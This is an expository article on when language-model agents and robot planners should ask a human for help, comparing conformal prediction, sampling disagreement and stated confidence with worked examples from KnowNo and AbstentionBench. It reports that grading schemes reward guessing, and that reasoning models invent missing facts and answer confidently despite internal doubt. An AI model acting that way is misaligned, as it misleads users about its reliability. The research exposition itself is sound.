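# Conformal prediction and sampling disagreement as triggers for asking a human, in language-model agents and robot planners

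## Why an agent's own word is a weak basis for deciding when to ask

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that predicts text, chooses actions such as calling a booking system, querying a database or directing a robot arm. At every step the agent can go ahead alone or stop and ask a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person telling a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The instruction fits both bowls, but heating the metal one may wreck the microwave or start a fire. If the robot asks which bowl the person meant, answering takes a few seconds.

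A help-seeking trigger is a rule that uses a measured signal to decide when an agent should ask a human. The easiest signal to obtain is the model's stated confidence, which is its own report, in words or as a number, of how sure it is. Two statistical alternatives don't need this report. Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Sampling methods run the same model several times and measure how much the outputs disagree. Both take more work than asking the model how sure it is, and the reason to use them is that stated confidence can be wrong.

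### Two errors, and the trade between them

Missed help means the agent acted alone when help would have improved the result, as when a robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave. The opposite error is a needless question, as when the robot asks which bowl to use although only one is on the counter. An agent that asks about everything never misses help, but answering it can take the person as much work as doing the planning. Ren and colleagues therefore want their robot to get enough help to reach a success rate that the user chooses, while asking for as little as possible.

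An agent that asks more often misses fewer cases where it needs help but also asks more needless questions, because the available signals do not separate good cases from bad ones cleanly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent working alone would carry out 80 of 100 instructions correctly and 20 wrongly, and that a person always gives the right answer when asked. The agent asks whenever its confidence signal falls below a cutoff. With a low cutoff, it might ask in 12 of the 20 bad cases and 10 of the 80 good ones. It then has 8 cases of missed help and 10 needless questions, and its help rate, the share of decisions on which it asks, is 22%. With a higher cutoff, it might ask in 18 of the 20 bad cases and 30 of the 80 good ones. Missed help falls to 2 cases, but needless questions triple and the help rate rises to 48%. Ren and colleagues saw the same tradeoff in simulated tabletop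 tasks, where the robot succeeded more often but also asked more often as they lowered the target failure rate (ε, the share of cases the user allows to go wrong) from 25% to 1%.

Reducing both errors at once requires a signal that better separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks a random success above a random failure. The invented example contains 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.75 would mean that the success has the higher score in 1,200 of them. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that gave 99% to every success and 98% to every failure would have a perfect AUROC, even though its percentages would be useless as probabilities. Usable probabilities also need calibration, which means that about 80% of the cases marked 80%, for example, should turn out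 right.

### Ambiguous requests and missing knowledge

The bowl instruction can leave two things unknown: which bowl the user meant, which only the user can say, and whether metal is safe in a microwave, which any competent adult can answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes a question that lacks only the first kind of information. A dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give. The arithmetic is trivial, but the question omits the dog's weight, which even a vet could not guess over the phone.

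The distinction matters for a trigger because a model can have all the relevant knowledge and still need to ask the user a question. It may strongly favour one bowl only because that reading is more common in its training text, and a trigger that detects only missing knowledge would not fire. If the agent does lack knowledge, it has to ask somebody who has it. Some questions have no known answer. Asking a person about those takes up their time without improving the result, so an agent that doesn't ask has not missed any useful help.

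### What a trigger can read

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. Before writing each one, it computes a probability, called the token probability, for every token it could write next. If a program labels the candidate actions A, B, C and D and has the model pick a letter, the probabilities of the letters can serve as scores for the actions.

The program then usually draws the next token at random from those probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to sum to 1. Two options at 0.8 and 0.2 stay the same at *T* = 1, become about 0.94 and 0.06 at *T* = 0.5, and become about 0.67 and 0.33 at *T* = 2. When *T* is near zero, the model produces its top choice almost every time. At higher temperatures, repeated runs can differ, and how much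 they differ is itself a useful signal.

Stated confidence is part of the text a model generates. When a model writes that it is 90% sure, it produces the "90" token by token like the rest of its answer, and nothing in that process ties the number to the probabilities inside the model or to its record of being right. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) compare the practical demands of the three signals in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*. Token probability requires no extra computation, but many of the strongest models do not consistently provide it. Sampling needs no access to the model's internals but multiplies the computation. Stated confidence needs no such access either and adds almost no computation, which explains its appeal, but it lacks a theoretical basis.

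### Why guessing pays

One reason to doubt an agent's own word is that developers often test models in ways that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a grader that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, give a proof they call trivial that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. The argument's importance depends on how common such graders are, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way. The tenth, WildBench,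 gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications.

Agents face the same incentive when they could ask a question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to the preprint, that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for requesting clarification. A coding agent that stops to ask what the user wants scores zero, the same as one that delivers broken code.

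Charging for mistakes changes the sum. Suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, for some threshold *t* between 0 and 1. The average gain from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points, and at *t* = 0.9 it costs 9. This is the cutoff from the earlier example with a price attached: the more a wrong action costs, the surer the agent should be before it acts alone.

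The argument shows which behaviour would score best under a given grader, but developers can ignore the score. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate on it than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Accuracy favours the guesser, as the argument predicts, but OpenAI built the abstaining model anyway. The formal result also covers only missing knowledge. If a user asks about phones and means land lines, an answer about mobile phones does not count as an error under the definition in the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues.

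*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a second pressure toward overconfidence. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a model can earn reward for sounding sure even when it is wrong.

### What happens when models should abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues, at Meta, built AbstentionBench to measure how often models abstain when they should. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, including some with false premises, some that nobody can answer, and some that leave out the user's intention or a necessary fact. They ran 20 models, mostly at temperature 0.8. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, counting caveats and requests for clarification as abstention. This judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time,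 so small differences between models are not very reliable.

How often the models abstained when they should have varied widely, from almost always on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost never on MediQ, a medical set. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared versions of Meta's Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found almost no change in average abstention. When models did abstain, they were generally right to. Their errors were mostly missed help, meaning that they answered when they should have abstained.

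Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, than in the ordinary models they were made from. It was lower even in mathematics, where this training raises accuracy. When the researchers deleted everything in a maths problem except the final question, the reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems but left abstention flat or lower. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, so the pattern may not hold for every reasoning model.

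The same study comes close to a direct test of the incentive argument. The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Over the earlier stages, abstention tended to improve on most kinds of question. But on questions with a missing fact, it fell sharply in the first stage, when the model learned from example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples contained too few such questions. In the last stage, the model earned reward for answers that a program could check as right or wrong, and abstention dropped afterward, as Kalai and colleagues would predict.

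The most useful result for designing a trigger is that reasoning models expressed more doubt in the text they wrote before answering than in their final answers, which were definite all the same. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution and then fail to abstain. If so, the information a trigger needs is present at some point in the process, but the final answer is a poor place to look for it. In AbstentionBench, a prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention without many more false alarms, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

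AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025 without telling them the penalty for a mistake. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and stated the scoring rule with each question. In the strictest versions, abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. This is equivalent to deducting 3 or 9 points for a mistake when a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. On this equivalent scale, all four scored below zero at both levels, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

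A negative score at the 75% level means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer. The scoring rule made answering worthwhile only above that accuracy. These were default settings on hard trivia, and the size of the shortfall may not carry over to other tasks. Still, the models were given the threshold and misjudged whether they were above it, which is the judgement an agent makes when it decides for itself whether to ask.

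Stated confidence is also a weak signal when agents are carrying out tasks. In tests by Oh and colleagues, it reached an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.69. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that it did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. When robot planners must write "certain" or "uncertain" before acting, the user also cannot set a failure rate for them.

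### What the statistical triggers measure instead

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in the autumn. No single reply expressed doubt, but the differences between them revealed it. A sampling trigger uses such disagreement to decide when to ask a human. In the SimpleQA study, Kalai and colleagues tried a very small version of this method, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it then judged the two answers inconsistent. When the scoring rule was stated, this worked better than the model's unaided judgement for all four models and at every penalty.

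Conformal prediction uses a calibration set of past cases with known correct answers to find how low the model's score for the correct option sometimes falls. It then sets a threshold low enough that the correct option will score above it in all but a share ε of new cases, provided that these resemble the old ones. The options above the threshold form the prediction set, and the agent asks if the set holds more than one. The method works even if the scores are not calibrated, which matters because training can distort them too. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's token probabilities were close to its success rate before reinforcement learning and less close afterwards.

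Both methods still depend on the same model's output. If the model wrongly takes "the bowl" to mean the metal one, with a token probability of 0.99, the prediction set will usually hold only that option, ten samples will probably all give that answer, and neither method will prompt the agent to ask. Conformal prediction at least counts such errors within the failure rate that the user agreed to. Agreement between samples does not limit the failure rate by itself.

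## Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

An agent that reads its model's token probabilities still needs a cutoff for when to ask a human. A developer could have it ask whenever two options score above 20%, but that number would be a guess, and because the probabilities may be inaccurate, the developer couldn't predict how often the agent would fail. Conformal prediction calculates the cutoff from past cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to work that Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published in 1998. The full method requires retraining the model for every possible answer to a new case, which is infeasible for a large language model. Split conformal prediction, a version from 2002, requires no retraining, only some labelled cases that were not used to train the model.

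### From past cases to a cutoff

For an agent that picks one action from a lettered list, the recipe that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) give in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* comes to four steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of *N* past cases and mark the correct option in each.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, a number that is high when the correct answer looks unlikely to the model. The simplest choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
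3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick out the one at rank ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q*.
4. In a new case, keep in the prediction set every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

Suppose a user accepts a failure rate of 10% and a developer has 19 labelled kitchen instructions. Their invented scores, from lowest to highest, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.97. The last score is 0.97 because the model gave the correct option a probability of only 0.03. The rank is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.82, so the agent keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.18.

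A user asks the robot to put the sponge in the sink, and there is one sponge in view. The model gives its four candidate actions 0.85, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02. Only the first reaches 0.18, so the robot goes ahead. The user then asks it to place the bowl in the microwave. The model gives 0.58 to the plastic bowl, 0.36 to the metal one, and 0.04 and 0.02 to two other actions. The actions for both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks which bowl the user meant.

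The set can also be empty. If the 18th score had been 0.30, the agent would keep only options with a probability of 0.70 or more, and neither bowl would qualify. Ren and colleagues' robot asks for help unless the set holds exactly one option, so it also asks when the set is empty.

### Why the correct option usually stays in

The guarantee concerns coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains a correct option. Its proof uses only the order of the scores. The new case also has a nonconformity score, equal to one minus the probability of its correct option. Nobody can compute this score before learning which option is correct, but the set contains that option exactly when the score is at most *q*.

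The new score can be ranked with the 19 old ones from smallest to largest, assuming for now that no two are equal. If the new case is the same sort of case as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. If it takes one of the first 18, at most 17 old scores are smaller, so *q*, the 18th smallest old score, is larger and the correct option stays in. If it comes 19th or 20th, at least 18 old scores are smaller, including *q*, and the correct option drops out. The correct option therefore stays in with probability 18/20, or 90%.

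With *N* cases and rank *k*, the same count gives a coverage of *k*/(*N* + 1), and the rounding in step 3 makes this at least 1 − ε. The "+ 1" is there because a new score can fall into *N* + 1 places among the *N* calibration scores. With 10 calibration cases and a 90% target, the 9th smallest score covers 90% of the calibration cases but only 82% of new ones, because only 9 of the 11 places lie below it. The formula gives ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, so the cutoff is the largest of the ten scores and the coverage is 10/11, or 91%.

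With too few calibration cases, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores. For example, with eight cases and a 10% failure rate, the threshold would be the 9th smallest of eight scores. The procedure then sets *q* to infinity and keeps every option, and the guarantee holds because the agent always asks a human. A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration cases for a 10% failure rate and at least 99 for a 1% rate.

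When no two scores are equal, coverage exceeds 1 − ε by at most 1/(*N* + 1), which is about a quarter of a percentage point for 400 cases. Ties can push it higher. For example, if the model gave every correct option the same probability, every score would equal *q* and the correct option would always be in the prediction set. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a developer can break ties by adding a little random noise to the scores.

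### Where exchangeability comes in

The proof depends on the new score being equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This follows from exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. If someone shuffled the 20 cases, no one could tell from the cases themselves which one was new.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent draws from one unchanging source. If a developer draws twenty instructions at random from one log without putting any back, they are exchangeable even though each draw changes what is left for the next. If the calibration cases come from one household and the new case comes from another with different crockery and habits, exchangeability will generally fail and the proof will no longer apply.

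The guarantee can also fail if the calibration cases were used to train the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a model usually fits the examples it learned from better than new ones, so its scores on those examples would be too low. The cutoff would then be too strict, and new correct options would miss it more often than the user had agreed to.

Similarly, the coverage guarantee no longer holds if a developer uses the calibration set to choose between two versions of the system. Angelopoulos and colleagues give this as an exercise, in which the reader keeps whichever of two trained models has the smaller error on the calibration cases and explains why the guarantee fails. The chosen model may have done better partly by luck on those cases, which makes its scores there look better than its scores on new ones. By the same reasoning, a developer who rewords a planner's prompt until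 it does well on the calibration set can no longer use that set for calibration. The developer can do any amount of tuning on other cases before calibrating.

### A poor model leads to more questions

The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. Coverage is at least 1 − ε even when the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but the prediction sets may then be large. For example, if a model always gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, every calibration score is 0.75 and the cutoff is 0.25. Every set contains all four options, so the agent asks a human every time.

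A model that is confidently wrong can have the same effect. Suppose that in 15 of the 19 calibration cases the model gives 0.97 to the correct option and 0.01 to each of the other three, while in the other 4 it gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to the correct one. The scores are 0.03 fifteen times and 0.99 four times. The 18th smallest is 0.99, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.01. That again means all four, so the robot asks even when its model is right and almost certain.

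If only one of the 19 cases had gone wrong in this way, the 18th smallest score would have been 0.03 and the robot would have acted alone every time, even when it was wrong. Confident errors go unnoticed as long as they are rarer than the failure rate the user allowed. Once they are more common than that, the cutoff falls low enough to include the correct options again, along with many wrong ones.

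So whether the guarantee is useful depends on the quality of the score. Angelopoulos and Bates consider scores that are random noise, where the set is a random sample of the options, large enough to contain the correct one as often as required. Ren and colleagues cite a result that if the model's probabilities are right, the simple score produces the smallest sets on average of any method with the same coverage.

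However, a small average set size does not guarantee few questions. Four sets with 1, 1, 1 and 5 options lead to one question, while four sets with two options each lead to four questions, although both groups average two options per set. The person answering may well prefer one long question to four short ones, which the theorem does not account for.

The simple score also tends to leave out the correct answer too often in hard cases and to keep too many options in easy ones. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an alternative called adaptive prediction sets. The score for a case is the sum of the model's probabilities from the most likely option down to the correct one. If the user meant the metal bowl in the microwave example, the simple score is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, while the adaptive score is 0.58 + 0.36 = 0.94. The developer finds *q* at the same rank as before, then adds options to the set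 in order of probability until their total reaches *q*. Coverage holds for either score, since the proof works with any score that the developer fixes before looking at the calibration cases. The adaptive version usually spreads the misses more evenly, but its sets are larger on average.

### The calibration set in hand

The 90% in the proof is an average over both the new cases that could come up and the sets of 19 cases the developer could have collected. A real developer collects one calibration set and then uses its threshold for months. If that set happens to contain unusually easy cases, the threshold will be too strict and coverage will stay below 90% for as long as the agent runs, even though other sets would have given more coverage than needed.

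The coverage varies from one set to another, and its distribution is known exactly. Once the threshold *q* is fixed, the coverage is the share of all future scores at or below *q*. If we replace each score with its percentile among all possible scores, the 19 random cases become 19 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 18th smallest of them. It therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2. In general the parameters are *N* + 1 − *v* and *v*, where *v* is (*N* + 1)ε rounded down.

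In the kitchen example, the average coverage is 90%, but the true coverage has a 42% chance of being below 90%, a 20% chance of being below 85%, and an 8% chance of being below 80%. More calibration cases narrow the spread. With the same ε of 10%, the chance of coverage below 85% falls to about 6% with 100 cases and about 0.1% with 400. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 cases for most purposes, which typically puts the coverage between 88% and 92%.

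A developer who has fewer cases can guard against an unlucky calibration set by calibrating at a stricter failure rate than the user asked for. Ren and colleagues do this for their robots with 400 calibration cases. They lower the rate until the 1% quantile of the Beta distribution of coverage reaches the target, which gives them 99% confidence that their particular calibration set delivers the coverage they want.

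For a target coverage of 85%, the uncorrected threshold is the score at rank ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341, and the chance that the true coverage is below 85% is about 48%. Rank 357 is the lowest that makes this chance small enough. It leaves 43 of the 400 calibration scores above the threshold. Coverage is below 85% exactly when the threshold lies below the worst 15% of all possible scores, which happens when no more than 43 calibration scores are in that worst 15%. The expected number is 60, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the binomial probability of 43 or fewer is roughly 0.8%. At rank 356 the count would be 44 or fewer, with a probability of about 1.3%, which is too high. Using rank 357 is the same as calibrating at a failure rate of 0.11 instead of 0.15, since ⌈401 × 0.89⌉ = 357.

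Vovk (2012) proves this binomial form of the correction in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. The paper also offers a simpler formula, which subtracts √(−ln δ / (2*N*)) from the failure rate, where δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky set. For *N* = 400 cases and δ = 1%, the formula subtracts 0.076, so the developer calibrates at a failure rate of about 0.074 instead of 0.15. This is safe but stricter than necessary, and the extra strictness leads to more questions. Even the exact correction adds questions, because it raises average coverage to 357/401, or 89%, for a user who would have been content with 85%.

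The correction also needs a stronger assumption. Exchangeability is enough for a guarantee that averages over calibration sets, but Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that a guarantee for one particular set requires independent draws from the same distribution. Without independence, the percentiles of the calibration scores may not converge to the true percentiles as the set grows.

The number of failures will vary from week to week even if the calibration set happens to give the intended coverage. If the true coverage is 85%, the share of covered cases among the next 100 will vary with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. Swings of this size are normal when a finished trigger is tested on a small sample, and don't by themselves suggest a mistake. A better check is to pool all the labelled cases, split them at random into calibration and test cases at least a hundred times,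 and see whether the average coverage is close to 1 − ε. This is quick because the scores only have to be computed once.

### An average over every kind of request

Coverage is also an average over requests. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one, overall coverage is 90%, which meets a 90% target. In the kitchen, the larger group might be requests to move things around and the smaller one requests to heat them, which are the most likely to start a fire. A robot could get every heating request wrong and still meet its target.

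A developer who knows which groups matter can calculate a separate threshold for each one from the calibration cases in that group. Vovk shows that coverage then holds within every group. The developer has to define the groups without looking at the calibration cases. The allowed failure rate can also differ between groups. Vovk's example is a spam filter, where throwing away a real email does more harm than letting an advertisement through. Similarly, a developer could let a robot fail 10% of the time when it moves dishes and 1% when it uses the microwave.

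Setting a separate threshold for each group requires more calibration data. Dividing 400 cases equally among ten groups leaves 40 for each, and at a target failure rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the coverage in each group rises from 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points. A group with a target failure rate of 1% needs at least 99 cases before the agent can leave out any option. If a group does not appear in the calibration set, its threshold is infinite and the agent always asks, which is a reasonable way to treat an unfamiliar kind of request.

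Dividing requests further cannot give each one its own guarantee, because without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee coverage for every individual input only by giving useless answers. Users would presumably like individual guarantees best, since a guarantee that holds on average can fail for people like them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for everyone under 25.

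Angelopoulos and colleagues set out the argument in detail. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage for each individual input, whatever the source of the cases. Pick any input that has zero probability of occurring, such as an exact set of continuous sensor readings, and any option, however implausible. Then suppose there is a second source, identical to the real one except that once in a billion draws it produces this input with the implausible option as the correct answer. Four hundred calibration cases from the second source would almost certainly look just like 400 from the real one, so the method would have to treat the two sources alike. But under the second source the implausible option is correct for that input, so the guarantee requires the set to contain it at least 90% of the time. The same reasoning applies to every other option.

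For a choice among a fixed number of options, Vovk's version of the theorem implies that the prediction set must contain at least 90% of them on average. With five options, the sets would average at least 4.5 options, so a robot using them would ask a human almost every time.

This theorem does not strictly apply to written instructions, because the same sentence can occur more than once. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when inputs come from a finite list, coverage for each input can be achieved by treating every distinct input as a group with its own threshold. However, the threshold is infinite for any instruction missing from the calibration set. People word their requests in so many ways that most instructions would be new, so the robot would still ask about nearly all of them.

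Barber and colleagues studied an intermediate guarantee, which requires coverage in every group that makes up at least some minimum share of the population, say 10%, without naming the groups in advance. A crude way to achieve this is to make the overall failure rate very low. If it is at most 0.5%, then even if every failure falls within one group that makes up 10% of cases, the failure rate in that group is at most 5%. They proved that, for predictions of a numerical quantity, no method can produce substantially shorter intervals than this crude one. But if the developer restricts the guarantee to a limited family of groups, such as patients similar to a given patient, useful predictions become possible again with enough data.

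Researchers have since proposed many methods that aim for something between an overall average and a guarantee for each case, as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) recounts, but the same limits apply to them. For a help-seeking trigger, this means somebody has to decide beforehand which kinds of request should have their own failure rate.

### Errors when the agent acts alone

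The most important cases for a trigger are those in which the prediction set holds a single option and the agent acts without asking. A guarantee of 90% coverage does not imply that the agent is right in 90% of these cases, though a user may well read it that way.

The agent's error rate when it acts alone can be higher than the overall failure rate. Suppose the failure rate is 10%, and out of 100 instructions the agent handles 40 alone and asks about 60. The prediction set lacks the correct option in 10 of the 100. If those 10 are spread evenly, 4 fall among the 40, and the agent is wrong 10% of the time when it acts alone. If all 10 fall among the 40, it is wrong 25% of the time. In general, the error rate when the agent acts alone is at most the overall failure rate divided by the share of cases it handles alone, by the same inequality that Barber and colleagues use for their crude method.

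There is some reason to expect the uneven outcome, since a set with one option has fewer chances to include the correct one than a set with three. The difference matters to the user because they can notice that the correct option is missing and stop the robot if it asks, but if it acts alone, it could put a metal bowl in the microwave before they can intervene.

With the cutoff of 0.18 from the worked example, an agent can act alone while in serious doubt. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16, and these are exactly right. Only the first option reaches the cutoff, so the agent goes ahead with an even chance of being wrong. If the model instead gives two options 0.80 and 0.20, both reach the cutoff and the agent asks, although its first choice is much more likely to be right. With this score, the decision to ask depends on whether any single runner-up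 reaches the cutoff, so the agent can miss the combined doubt from several weak runners-up.

The benefit of lowering ε is limited because it also lowers the cutoff, which makes the sets larger and leaves fewer cases for the agent to handle alone. If the agent handled 40% of cases alone, an overall failure rate of 2% would cap the error rate among them at 5%. If that share dropped to 20%, the cap would rise to 10%. If the share is ε or less, there is no cap, because every one of those actions could be a failure.

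Developers can at least measure the problem. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend grouping test cases by the size of their prediction sets (one option, two, or more than two) and calculating the coverage for each group. The coverage for one-option sets is the agent's success rate when it acts without asking a human. To guarantee that rate in advance, a developer has to calibrate for it directly, which is known as selective classification.

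## Building the trigger into a robot planner

The conformal calculation starts from a list of options with a score for each, but an instruction such as "put the Coke in the drawer" doesn't come with a list. KnowNo, the planner that Ren and colleagues built at Princeton and Google DeepMind, therefore has the language model write the list and then choose from it. Several later planners keep this design and change one part.

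### From an instruction to five letters

An object detector turns the camera image into a line of text listing the objects in view, such as a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi on the counter. A program puts this line into a prompt with the user's instruction and a few examples from other scenes, and the model writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning. In this scene, they might be picking up the Coke, putting it in the top drawer, putting it in the bottom drawer, and picking up the Pepsi. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It then prompts the model to answer with the single letter of the correct option. The scores are the model's probabilities for the five letters, rescaled to sum to 1.

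The fifth option covers cases where the model doesn't propose the right action. It ensures that every case has a correct option for calibration to score. If the set contains the fifth option and none of the listed steps is what the user meant, the user tells the robot what to do.

Giving each action one letter avoids two problems with scoring an action by the probability of the whole sentence that describes it. First, a sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer sentences tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a step written in 6 tokens gets 0.53 and one written in 12 tokens gets 0.28, however sensible the two steps are. Second, sentences that describe the same action, such as "put the Coke in the top drawer" and "open the top drawer and put the Coke inside", split its probability between them.

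Ren and colleagues checked this by running the same conformal procedure on sentence probabilities in simulated tabletop tasks, with a target failure rate of 15%. When the instructions were vague about number ("a few blocks"), the options varied most in length, and the robot asked in every task instead of 79% of them. When the instructions used odd names for objects, the options were closer in length, and the robot asked in 32% of tasks instead of 18%.

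Length is probably not the only problem, because correcting for it did not improve the help rates. Ren and colleagues tried perplexity, a standard score that averages over the tokens instead of multiplying their probabilities, and the help rates were 100% and 36%. They suggest that asking a multiple-choice question also makes the model's confidence more accurate.

### From coverage to completed tasks

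If the prediction set does not contain exactly one option, KnowNo turns the remaining options into an ordinary question, such as whether the user likes peanut butter. The user then picks an option, or stops the robot if none is right.

Ren and colleagues prove that under this rule the share of completed tasks is at least as high as the coverage. If the set contains only the correct option, the robot carries it out. If it also contains others, the user picks the correct one. The task fails only when the set lacks the correct option, which happens in at most a fraction ε of cases.

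This argument depends on three things that conformal prediction doesn't ensure. First, the user has to answer correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming this without trying to make its questions easy to answer. Second, perception has to be accurate. If the detector reports a metal bowl as plastic, the model may choose an action that suits the reported scene but is wrong for the real one. Third, the arm has to carry out the plan, and KnowNo's score doesn't include an estimate of whether it will succeed. SayCan, an earlier planner that Lin and colleagues describe, combined the language model's score for a skill with a learned estimate of whether the skill would succeed in the current physical state.

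When a request has several acceptable answers, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option with the highest score, so the guarantee is that the set contains at least one acceptable option. In one test, a user asked for a drink when there was a bottled tea, a Red Bull and a Pepsi on the counter. Any of the three was acceptable, and the set contained only the tea, so the robot had no reason to ask.

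In a more worrying case that looks the same from the outside, a Sprite and a Coke were on the counter, and the user said to put the soda in the drawer. KnowNo's set held one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. This was a success because the user had meant the Coke and the top drawer. But the instruction didn't specify which soda or which drawer, and Ren and colleagues attribute the choice of drawer to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the user had meant the middle drawer, the same decision would have been a failure.

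### Tabletop tests against simpler rules

In the simulated tests, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table. Each instruction was ambiguous in one of three ways: unusual names ("receptacle" for a bowl), vague numbers, or vague positions ("next to the green bowl", when the user meant a particular side). The language model was Google's PaLM-2L, from 2023. Ren and colleagues set the target success rate at 85% and ran 200 trials of each method on each kind of instruction.

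They compared KnowNo with four other ways of deciding when to ask:

- Simple Set uses the same letter probabilities but takes them at face value. It adds options in order of probability until their total passes the target.
- Ensemble Set does the same with a different score, namely how often the model picks each letter in 20 runs with different examples in the prompt.
- Prompt Set tells the model to write out the set of options that could be right.
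- Binary has the model propose one action and then write "certain" or "uncertain".

Simple Set can make the robot ask when a calibrated rule would not. Suppose the target is 90% and the model gives its five options probabilities of 0.80, 0.08, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02. Simple Set needs three options for their total to pass 0.90, so the robot asks. With the calibrated cutoff of 0.18 from the earlier kitchen example, only the first option stays in the set, so the robot acts.

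KnowNo came closest to the 85% target success rate overall. Simple Set and Ensemble Set did not hit it consistently, and the two prompt-based methods missed by more, since neither lets the user set a failure rate. The misses grew as the instructions became more ambiguous. When the instructions described positions vaguely, Prompt Set succeeded in only 35% of tasks.

Reaching a target success rate means little if the planner has to ask every time, so Ren and colleagues also varied ε and compared help rates at equal success. KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set, by up to 24% in the more ambiguous tasks. Ensemble Set did well at moderate success levels, but it takes 20 times the computation, and beyond some point more help brought no more success. In some scenarios none of the 20 runs picked the correct letter, so that letter's score was zero. Binary also did well at some success levels, but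 it gives the person answering no options to choose from.

### The kitchen robot

The same planner then ran on a one-armed wheeled robot in an office kitchen with drawers, three waste bins, a microwave and a portable stove. Some requests were plain, some needed common sense ("it is rotten, can you dispose of it?" with an apple and a bottle of water on the counter), and some were potentially dangerous, such as the one about the bowl in the microwave. The target was again 85%.

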